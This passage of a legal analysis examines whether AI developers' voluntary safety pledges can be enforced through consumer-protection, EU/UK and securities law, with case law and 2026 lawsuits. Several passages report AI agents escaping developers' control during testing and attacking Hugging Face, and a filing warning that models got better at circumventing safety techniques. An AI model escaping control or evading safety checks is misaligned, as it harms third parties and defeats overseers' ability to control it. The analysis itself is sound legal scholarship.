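A president can now fire commissioners for bringing a case he dislikes, or for not bringing one he wants. Trump has little reason to care about pledges that his predecessor obtained, some of which concern bias. He has more reason to care about the Joint Commitment, which he signed himself, though he could just as easily tell the FTC to be lenient with a company he favours. Anthropic has told investors that it expects to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. If the FTC enforced a pledge against Anthropic but ignored the same breach by a friendlier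 company, the case might still be legally sound, but it would do little to persuade other companies that their promises bind them.

A developer with allies in one administration may still face FTC action under the next. The next president takes office in January 2029, less than three years after any breach in the second half of 2026, so a new commission might still be in time to seek refunds. It could also seek an order against a misleading page that was still online. An order doesn't protect the public permanently, though, because a later commission can cancel it, as the FTC did with its order against Rytr.

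## State consumer law and its European counterpart

Every American state has a consumer protection law, and an attorney general who can enforce it without answering to the president. These laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP laws) mostly resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, and judges in many states take guidance from the FTC's interpretations. Much of the argument about whether a safety pledge misleads reasonable consumers therefore applies under state law too. But an attorney general can usually seek civil penalties for a first offence, which the FTC can't, and in many states consumers can also sue.

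The maximum penalty varies by state. California's main statute allows up to $2,500 per violation. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation. The total also depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

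Many states may also bring claims against a company at once. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### The three branches of California's law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is probably the most important of the state laws, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

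Under the unlawful branch, a plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a violation of some other law. A voluntary commitment is not a law, so the plaintiff has to find one that the same conduct violates, which might be California's frontier AI statute. A consumer might also try to base a claim on Section 5 of the FTC Act, even though only the FTC can sue under that Act directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to base a UCL claim on a federal banking statute after Congress had repealed their right to sue under it.

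The fraudulent branch fits a broken pledge best. The plaintiff must show that the practice is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public but, despite the branch's name, doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive them.

California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice, some ask whether the practice goes against a policy the legislature has declared, and some apply the federal test for unfairness. If a developer skipped a safety test and no accident followed, it would have a decent defence under the first and third approaches, because the harm is still hypothetical. The second approach is more promising for a plaintiff, who could cite the frontier AI statute as evidence of the legislature's policy.

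### Who has lost money or property

Until 2004 almost anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. The attorney general does not have to meet this requirement.

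The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." contained foreign parts. The California Supreme Court held that they had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label, even though the locks worked. A chatbot subscriber could make the same argument if the company had promised outside testing of its model and none had taken place.

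But a subscriber who claims the pledge was deceptive must also have relied on it, as the California Supreme Court held for private deception claims in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). Few subscribers could truthfully testify that they had read the White House commitments before subscribing, and users of a free version have paid nothing. Even a successful private plaintiff can get only restitution and an injunction under the UCL, because the law provides no damages and reserves civil penalties for public prosecutors.

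Advocacy groups can also meet the requirement by showing that they spent staff time responding to a threat to their existing mission, but they can't count the cost of the lawsuit itself. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's referral policy, and the California Supreme Court accepted this as a loss of money or property.

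### Nike's statements about its factories

No American court appears to have ruled on an AI safety pledge under these laws. The closest cases concern companies' public statements about labour conditions and the environment. Like safety pledges, these statements describe how a company behaves, and customers can't check them by using the product.

In the 1990s Nike faced accusations that workers in its suppliers' Asian factories endured abuse and illegally low pay. It responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying among other things that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the UCL and the state's false advertising law, alleging that these statements were false. Nike replied that the First Amendment protected its statements because they were part of a public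 debate.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the statements were commercial speech, which states can punish if it is false or misleading. The majority considered three things:

- **The speaker:** Nike sold shoes and clothing.
- **The audience:** Nike was addressing customers, or people such as reporters who were likely to pass the message on to them.
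- **The content:** Nike was making factual statements about its own operations in order to protect its sales.

*Kasky* helps answer one of the main objections to enforcing the AI pledges, which is that the companies made them to governments. The companies signed in front of reporters, who were bound to pass the news on to customers. A Californian court following *Kasky* might therefore count the signing itself as commercial speech, even if the company never posted the pledge on its website. The content of the pledges fits the case less easily, because Nike described what its suppliers were already paying, while a developer promising outside tests describes what it will do later.

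The decision is also less secure than it looks. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Nike settled that year by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false. Kasky claimed no loss of his own, so Proposition 64 would now prevent him from suing.

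### Environmental goals at Coca-Cola and JBS

Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in Washington, DC, in 2021. It alleged that the company portrayed itself as sustainable while being one of the world's largest sources of plastic pollution. Many of the company's statements were about the future, such as a goal of making all its packaging recyclable by 2025. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it thought these statements were too aspirational to be false.

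In *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that decision. It held that an aspirational statement can mislead consumers about what a company is doing now, even if the statement isn't about a particular product. It also held that a court can consider the overall impression left by several statements, even if none of them is false by itself. The court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled consumers, because at that stage judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. But the ruling weakens the defence that a safety pledge was only a statement of good intentions.

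Earth Island didn't have to show that it had lost money, because the District of Columbia's consumer law lets non-profit and public interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers. An advocacy group can therefore bring a claim about a pledge much more easily in Washington than in San Francisco.

In 2024 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the American arm of JBS, the world's largest meat company, for deceptive practices and false advertising. JBS had advertised that it was "committing to be net zero by 2040", which means eliminating or offsetting all its greenhouse gas emissions. The advertising industry's own watchdog had told JBS in 2023 to drop the claim. James alleged that the company had no viable plan to reach the target and had not even calculated all the emissions in its supply chain.

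A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint but let James amend it, and the parties settled in November 2025. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million for agricultural programmes in New York and to report to the attorney general on its environmental marketing for three years. It could keep advertising net zero by 2040 as long as it called this a goal or ambition rather than a pledge or commitment. The settlement stopped JBS from overstating its promise but did not require it to reduce its emissions. A similar settlement with an AI developer might change the words on its website without changing its testing.

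James argued that she did not have to wait until 2040 to see whether JBS would keep its promise, because the company had nothing to support the promise when it made it. The same argument would work against a developer that signed the White House commitments without arranging for any outside testing, but not against one that had set aside a budget for testers and later changed its mind. *Earth Island* is more useful against the second developer, because the plaintiff can compare the impression the company gives today with what it does today.

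### The non-profits' suit to stop frontier AI

Four non-profits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the UCL in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

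The groups call five practices unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists as:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
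5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

ABC News reports that they also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance, because AI systems threaten people's health and disrupt their use of computers and other property. Nuisance is illegal in California, so it could support a claim under the UCL's unlawful branch.

The case does not depend on broken promises. None of the five practices consists of breaking a commitment, and a company that had never signed a pledge could face the same claim. The opening allegations in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rely on recent hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might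 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings may help prove that the companies knew of the danger.

This approach makes some sense because the groups are not alleging deception, so they don't have to show that they relied on anything the companies said. But they could also use the promise that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all made in Seoul to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. The groups could argue that they are asking the court for something the companies had already agreed to do, though they would then have to prove that a particular model had crossed a particular threshold.

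The order the groups want will be hard to get. To satisfy the rule on lost money or property, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work. This is plausible for Public Citizen, which campaigns on many issues. It is less convincing for the Alliance for Secure AI, whose planned work is presumably about AI safety already. California judges can also decline a UCL case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering a freeze on frontier AI surely comes close to that. Two months before the groups filed, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' scepticism about suing before a disaster happens.

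Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed a response in court by the next day.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Several states have brought cases that come closer to enforcing a promise. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such an order would require something similar to the outside scrutiny that OpenAI promised in 2023. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said after the filing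 that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users. Nebraska's case relies on its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a newer law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

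The word "adequate" could cause the states trouble, because OpenAI can argue that adequacy is a matter of opinion. The White House pledge on outside testing would be more useful to them, since OpenAI's records would show whether the tests took place.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is the closest to the example case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says that OpenAI had in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more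 than 80 times during testing.

These assurances are about OpenAI's current practices, so the state avoids the difficulties of suing over a promise about the future. It still has to identify public statements that were misleading, because breaking an internal policy doesn't deceive people who haven't heard of it. A published safety framework would therefore be better evidence than a private policy.

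In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's objection that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. This may be a fair criticism of the attorney general's choice of target, but it is a weak defence. Barmann also writes that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which go to the government and do not depend on anyone's losses.

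The case also shows that subpoenas can work slowly. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The attorney general was still able to file a detailed complaint without most of the records he wanted, partly because Hugging Face and others had discovered some of the incidents themselves.

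### The example case in a state court

An attorney general who can prove that the developer in the example case skipped outside testing has a fairly strong claim under the fraudulent branch of California's law. The state does not have to find a customer who read the pledges on the developer's website or lost money. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 Californian subscribers, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, although judges can impose far less.

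The reliance rule makes a subscriber's case much weaker. The best private plaintiff might be a small business that asked about testing before subscribing and was sent a link to the pledges in reply. It could seek the difference between what it paid and what an untested model was worth, perhaps a few dollars a month.

An advocacy group could instead sue in Washington, DC, where it could rely on *Earth Island* and would not need to have suffered a loss. It would again have difficulty getting evidence, unless the developer's own safety report described only internal tests.

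### Article 6(2)(b) of the EU directive

European law has a rule written for this kind of broken promise. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers businesses that sell to consumers. Under Article 6(2)(b), a trader misleads consumers if it fails to comply with a commitment in a code of conduct, provided that:

- the trader has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
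- the trader indicates in a commercial practice that it is bound by the code;
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken.

Under the directive, a breach of the code can itself be misleading if it meets these conditions, so nobody has to prove that the trader was insincere when it signed. American lawyers, by contrast, have to argue about whether a broken promise amounts to a false statement.

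The Seoul text is probably a code of conduct. The directive defines one as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by a member state's law, that sets out how traders who undertake to be bound by it will behave in particular practices or sectors. The Seoul signatories agreed to common rules for developing frontier AI, and no law required them to do so. It would be hard for them to argue that they never undertook to be "bound" because they called the commitments voluntary. Joining a code is always voluntary, and "committing" to a list of actions is most naturally read as undertaking to do them.

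A company's own safety framework is less likely to qualify, because it sets rules for only one trader. If xAI breached its own threshold, for example, a regulator might need to show that this also breached the Seoul commitments, or rely on a different part of the directive.

Whether a commitment is firm and verifiable depends on which part of the Seoul text is at issue:

| Seoul commitment | Firm? | Verifiable? |
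|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Yes | Yes, by anyone |
| Explain changes to the company's approach in public | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the old version |
| Not develop or deploy a model above the risk threshold | Once the company has set a threshold | Only if others can measure the risk |
| Carry out internal and external red-teaming | Probably, though with no stated frequency | Yes, by an authority that can obtain the records |
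| Consider independent evaluations "as appropriate" | No | Hardly |
| "Continually invest" in managing risk | No | No |

The directive doesn't specify who must be able to verify a commitment. If ordinary consumers had to be able to, almost no safety pledges would qualify except pledges to publish documents. It seems more sensible to ask whether an authority or court could verify the commitment, since consumers can rarely check a factory's compliance with a code either.

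Article 6(2)(b) also applies only if the developer told consumers that it was bound. The directive covers only practices "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers", so a signature at a summit probably isn't enough. The list on the example developer's website is much better evidence, especially if a product page links to it. Mistral AI, which sells a chatbot from Paris and missed the deadline for a safety framework, would be an obvious defendant if it had told customers that it was bound by the Seoul commitments.

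The effect on consumers is probably the hardest condition to meet. The directive's standard is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which is less generous than the FTC's standard, under which a significant minority can be protected. The directive also lacks the FTC's presumption that express claims about safety matter to buyers. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that the consumer's decision can include entering a shop as well as making a purchase, so opening a chatbot's subscription page might also count. The directive does not protect business customers, who are the most likely to care whether a model with access to their files has passed an outside test.

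The Seoul text creates an extra problem in the example developer's case because its signatories didn't promise external red-teaming for every release. A developer that hired outside testers for its previous model could say that it generally follows the practice. The White House text is firmer because it covers all major releases within its scope, and the directive's definition doesn't exclude a code written in the United States.

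Regulators can also rely on the directive's ordinary ban on false information, which expressly covers a product's risks, "the extent of the trader's commitments" and the results of tests on the product. A false statement that outsiders had tested a model would fall under this ban even if no code required the test.

National authorities enforce the directive, and competitors and consumer organisations can bring claims in court. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice must also have access to remedies such as compensation. When authorities in several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned.

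The EU has gone further on environmental promises. Since September 2026, a company advertising its future environmental performance has needed verifiable public commitments, a detailed and realistic plan, and regular checks by an independent expert. These requirements would have covered most of New York's complaint about JBS. There is no equivalent for promises about AI safety.

### The British version

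Britain copied Article 6(2)(b) almost word for word into regulations in 2008, while still in the EU. Those regulations made most misleading actions a crime but exempted breaches of a code of conduct. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced them in April 2025 and keeps a similar rule on codes. The conditions would apply to the Seoul text in much the same way, so a British customer would also need to have seen the company present itself as bound by it.

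The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer regulator, can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, even for a first offence. Previously, it had to go to court. The British government named no enforcer when it announced the Seoul commitments, but the regulator could now punish a company that advertised them to consumers and then broke a firm commitment.

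## Liability to investors for statements about safety

Federal securities law lets investors sue over false statements on almost any subject that matters to the value of their shares, and safety can matter a great deal. Investors may also lose far more from a false claim about testing than customers do. A pension fund that bought the developer's shares may have lost millions, compared with a few dollars a month for a chatbot subscriber who believed the claim. Investors can often sue without having read the developer's pledge, which gives them a practical advantage over customers.

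### The two main claims

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942. The rule prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling any security. A private investor must prove that:

- the company made a material misstatement, or left out a fact it needed to include to stop its own words from misleading;
- it did so intentionally or recklessly;
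- the investor relied on the misstatement when buying or selling;
- the misstatement caused the investor a loss.

Most subscribers' deception claims in California would fail because the subscribers could not prove reliance, but investors in a listed company seldom have this problem. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let such investors presume reliance, on the theory that a share's market price reflects public information and anyone who pays that price relies on that information indirectly. A pension fund could therefore sue over a testing pledge that none of its managers had seen.

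The rule also covers private share sales. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares. This matters for OpenAI, whose current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. Buyers in a private sale can't use the presumption of reliance in *Basic*, because there is no public market price. But they can ask for written assurances about testing and then prove they relied on them.

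Intent is harder to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to include in their complaint facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they have seen any of the company's documents. In the example case, they would need something like a leaked message in which an executive approved the release knowing that no outsider had tested the model.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is narrower but much stricter. It covers registration statements, the documents a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. If a registration statement contained a material error when it took effect, the company is liable even if the error was innocent. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are liable too unless they investigated reasonably. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the cover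 of Anthropic's filing lists 22 underwriters. This liability gave each of them a reason to ask for proof of the company's statements to buyers about safety.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements? | Any that reach investors, including those on a website | Those in the registration statement |
| Who can sue? | People who bought or sold the affected shares | People who can trace their shares to that registration |
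| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
| Reliance | Necessary, though courts presume it for most listed shares | Usually unnecessary |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The defendant must prove that something else did |

Someone who bought shares in the offering itself can easily satisfy the tracing rule, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). The rule becomes much harder to satisfy once employees and early backers sell their unregistered shares on the same exchange, because a later buyer usually can't tell which kind of share they got.

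### Promises about the future

In 1995, Congress gave companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from private lawsuits in either of two main situations. In the first, the company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might turn out differently. In the second, the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

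Management's plans for future operations count as forward-looking under the law, so a pledge to have outside experts test the next model probably qualifies. But the safe harbour covers only companies that were already filing reports with the SEC when they made the statement, so Microsoft could invoke it for its 2023 pledges, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private, could not. The White House text lacks the required warnings, but an investor would still have to prove that Microsoft knew in July 2023 that it would not keep its word.

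The safe harbour does not cover statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Congress wanted to protect established companies, whose forecasts investors can compare with a track record. Investors in an IPO have little to rely on except the prospectus. The safe harbour would therefore not cover a developer's promise in its IPO prospectus to have outsiders test every major model.

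Courts give companies some protection from investor lawsuits over predictions that come with specific warnings. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), bondholders of the Taj Mahal casino sued over a prospectus in which the borrowers said they believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debts. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the prospectus contained so many specific warnings that no reasonable investor could have taken the prediction as a guarantee. This doctrine still applies to IPOs, which is one reason companies warn of so many alarming risks in their prospectuses.

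Even without the safe harbour, a broken promise is not automatically a false statement. Section 11 does not require intent, but the statement must have been untrue or misleading when the registration took effect. A developer that had arranged outside testing by then and cancelled it a year later would therefore have a good defence.

### Hewlett-Packard and Cigna

Judges have often refused to treat general statements about good conduct as facts that investors can rely on. Two appeals decisions would be especially useful to an AI developer.

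Hewlett-Packard strengthened its code of conduct after a 2006 scandal over spying on directors and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly endorsed the code, then resigned in 2010 after an investigation found he had broken it by submitting inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them about its ethics. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the claim. It called a code of conduct "inherently aspirational" and pointed out that Hewlett-Packard had never claimed everyone followed it.

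The court also reasoned that companies effectively have to publish such codes, so it would be odd to hold them liable for doing so whenever someone misbehaves. That reasoning doesn't fit the White House and Seoul commitments, which companies could have declined to sign. It might fit safety frameworks better now that California requires large developers to publish them, because a developer could argue that investors should read less into a document the law required.

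In the second decision, *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the American health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the statements were too generic to mislead a reasonable investor. The court added that Cigna had described the rules as complex and changeable, which suggested caution rather than confidence.

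A developer that writes that it "has established policies to manage catastrophic risk" would probably defeat an investor's claim on the same ground. A developer that praises its own safety culture probably would too, because such praise is puffery in securities law, much as it is in consumer law. But neither company had said anything as definite as the White House pledge on outside testing. A closer comparison would be if Cigna had told investors that an independent auditor checked every Medicare plan before it went on sale.

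### BP and SolarWinds

Two other cases show how a statement about safety or security can become specific enough to support a claim.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker recommended changes to BP's process safety, meaning its methods for preventing fires, leaks and explosions. BP then told investors about its progress, including the introduction of a new management system across its operations. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP was leasing from a contractor, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Investors alleged that the new system did not cover leased rigs.

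In rulings from 2012 onward, Judge Keith Ellison in Houston dismissed the claims about some of BP's statements and let others proceed. A company takes little risk by saying that it cares about safety, but it takes more by describing its progress on a particular reform, because investors can compare the description with what was happening in practice, in BP's case on its rigs. BP's position also resembles that of the AI developers because no statute had required it to adopt the recommendations it was reporting on.

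SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, claimed in a security statement on its website that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia later inserted malicious code into its software. The SEC sued the company in 2023, alleging among other things that it had used the password "solarwinds123" and given far too many employees administrative rights.

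In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including claims over press releases and blog posts whose wording he considered too general. He let the fraud claim over the company's security statement proceed. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too, and customers' trust was important to a company that sold software to governments and large businesses.

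This answers one of the developers' best arguments, that they addressed their pledges to people who were not investors. The example developer's list of commitments is on a public website, as the SolarWinds statement was. But the SolarWinds statement described the company's current practices, and an investor would first have to persuade the court, as the FTC would, that the developer's list also describes current practices.

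The ruling is also weaker than a final judgment. Judge Engelmayer had to assume the SEC's allegations were true, and the agency dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Private investors had already settled their lawsuit against SolarWinds for $26 million.

A developer might try to avoid stating facts by writing "we believe our models are safe to release". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a model is safe, without having run the tests that readers would expect, could mislead them in the same way.

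### Silence and half-truths

The simplest way for a developer to avoid making a false statement about testing is to say nothing about it, and the Supreme Court made silence legally safer in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure. The company rented out tanks for storing high-sulphur fuel oil, which an international rule was about to restrict in shipping. It did not discuss the rule with investors, and its shares fell by about 41% when it revealed in 2018 that customers were renting less storage.

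In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the investor Moab Partners argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose a threat to its business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to speak. A half-truth does violate it. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. If he doesn't mention it, that is silence, but if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, that is a half-truth.

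If the example developer's filings and website contained nothing about outside testing, investors would therefore have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) just because it skipped that testing. They might have one if the developer announced that the model had "passed extensive red-teaming" without disclosing that only its own staff took part. Readers who knew of the White House pledge would naturally assume that outsiders had been involved.

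A risk warning can also be a half-truth. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug, and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a warning about something that might happen can mislead if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that warns it "may be unable to meet" its voluntary commitments could therefore mislead investors if it has already broken them by releasing an untested model.

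The rule on silence is different in an IPO, because Section 11 expressly covers the omission of facts that SEC regulations require a company to disclose. Those regulations require a company to describe its material risks, so a developer whose next model had failed an important safety test would risk liability by leaving the failure out of its registration statement.

### The SEC's settlements over "AI washing"

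The SEC can also act by itself. It does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and for some violations it needs to show only negligence. From 2024 it brought a series of cases over what its officials called "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI:

| Company | What the SEC objected to | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | It claimed to use clients' data in its investment algorithms, but did not | $225,000 |
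| Global Predictions (2024) | It called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital (2024) | It raised almost $4 million with false claims about AI trading | $310,000 in penalties from two executives, and about $214,000 repaid by one of them |
| Presto Automation (2025) | It overstated how far its drive-through software replaced human order-takers | No penalty |

These sums are too small to matter to a frontier developer, and none of the cases concerned safety. The first two companies were investment advisers, which owe their clients special duties. Presto is the closest precedent, because its shares were listed and it was describing what its own product could do. The SEC decided against a penalty partly because Presto was short of money, a reason that would not apply to Meta.

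All four companies made claims about the present that their own records contradicted. A developer that falsely told investors that outsiders had tested its latest model would resemble these companies much more closely than one that broke a promise to arrange such tests.

### Which signatories have public shareholders

Most of the companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments, or their owners, now have listed shares.

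| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Listed in the United States | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google (through Alphabet), IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and xAI (through SpaceX) |
| Listed abroad | Naver and Samsung Electronics in Seoul; Minimax and Zhipu in Hong Kong |
| Planning to list | OpenAI |

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also preparing to list, with the law firms Cooley and Wachtell working on the offering. OpenAI has since delayed its IPO, probably until 2027, according to Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026).

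People who buy Samsung shares in Seoul or Zhipu shares in Hong Kong generally cannot use Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that the rule covers only purchases and sales of securities listed on American exchanges, and purchases and sales of other securities made within the United States.

A stock market listing also matters less if AI is a small part of the company's business. Apple's investors might not care that it skipped an outside test of a language model, because most of its income comes from phones. Anthropic sells little except access to its models, so a restriction on one of them could affect much of its revenue. The same safety claim is therefore more likely to be material if Anthropic makes it than if Apple does.

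### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its plans public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and had filed three amendments by 17 November. The registration took effect on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Buyers of these shares, priced at about $81.3 billion in total, may be able to sue under Section 11.

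Anthropic is unusually frank about danger in the filing. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). These warnings would help Anthropic in court, because someone who bought the shares could hardly claim that it had hidden the possibility of inadequate safeguards.

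Anthropic's statements about its commitments mix aspiration and fact. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A court following *Singh* would almost certainly consider this too general to support a claim. The cover does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments.

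The company was much more specific about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had promised at Seoul to maintain. In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" on its website, but the warning is still a definite statement to investors about how the company expects the policy to affect it.

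When Anthropic meets the definition could therefore matter in law. If its researchers had already concluded by 18 November that the company met it, and the registration statement still contained the word "may", buyers could argue, as Alphabet's investors did, that Anthropic had described an existing fact as a possibility. Nothing in the public record suggests that this happened. The amendment looks more like an effort to avoid the problem, since it added the warning one week after the first filing.

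The same question arises over a warning about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor would want to know whether that ability had already declined, but a decline would be hard to prove because researchers disagree about how to measure alignment.

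Outside the filing, Anthropic has also published an online summary of its safety practices, which it described in August 2025 as information on how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Because the phrase doesn't specify which commitments Anthropic was meeting, it is difficult to call false, though a more detailed claim further down the page could be a half-truth. Section 11 wouldn't normally apply, because the summary is separate from the registration statement. Rule 10b-5 could apply if investors bought shares while the summary was misleading and Anthropic knew it was misleading.

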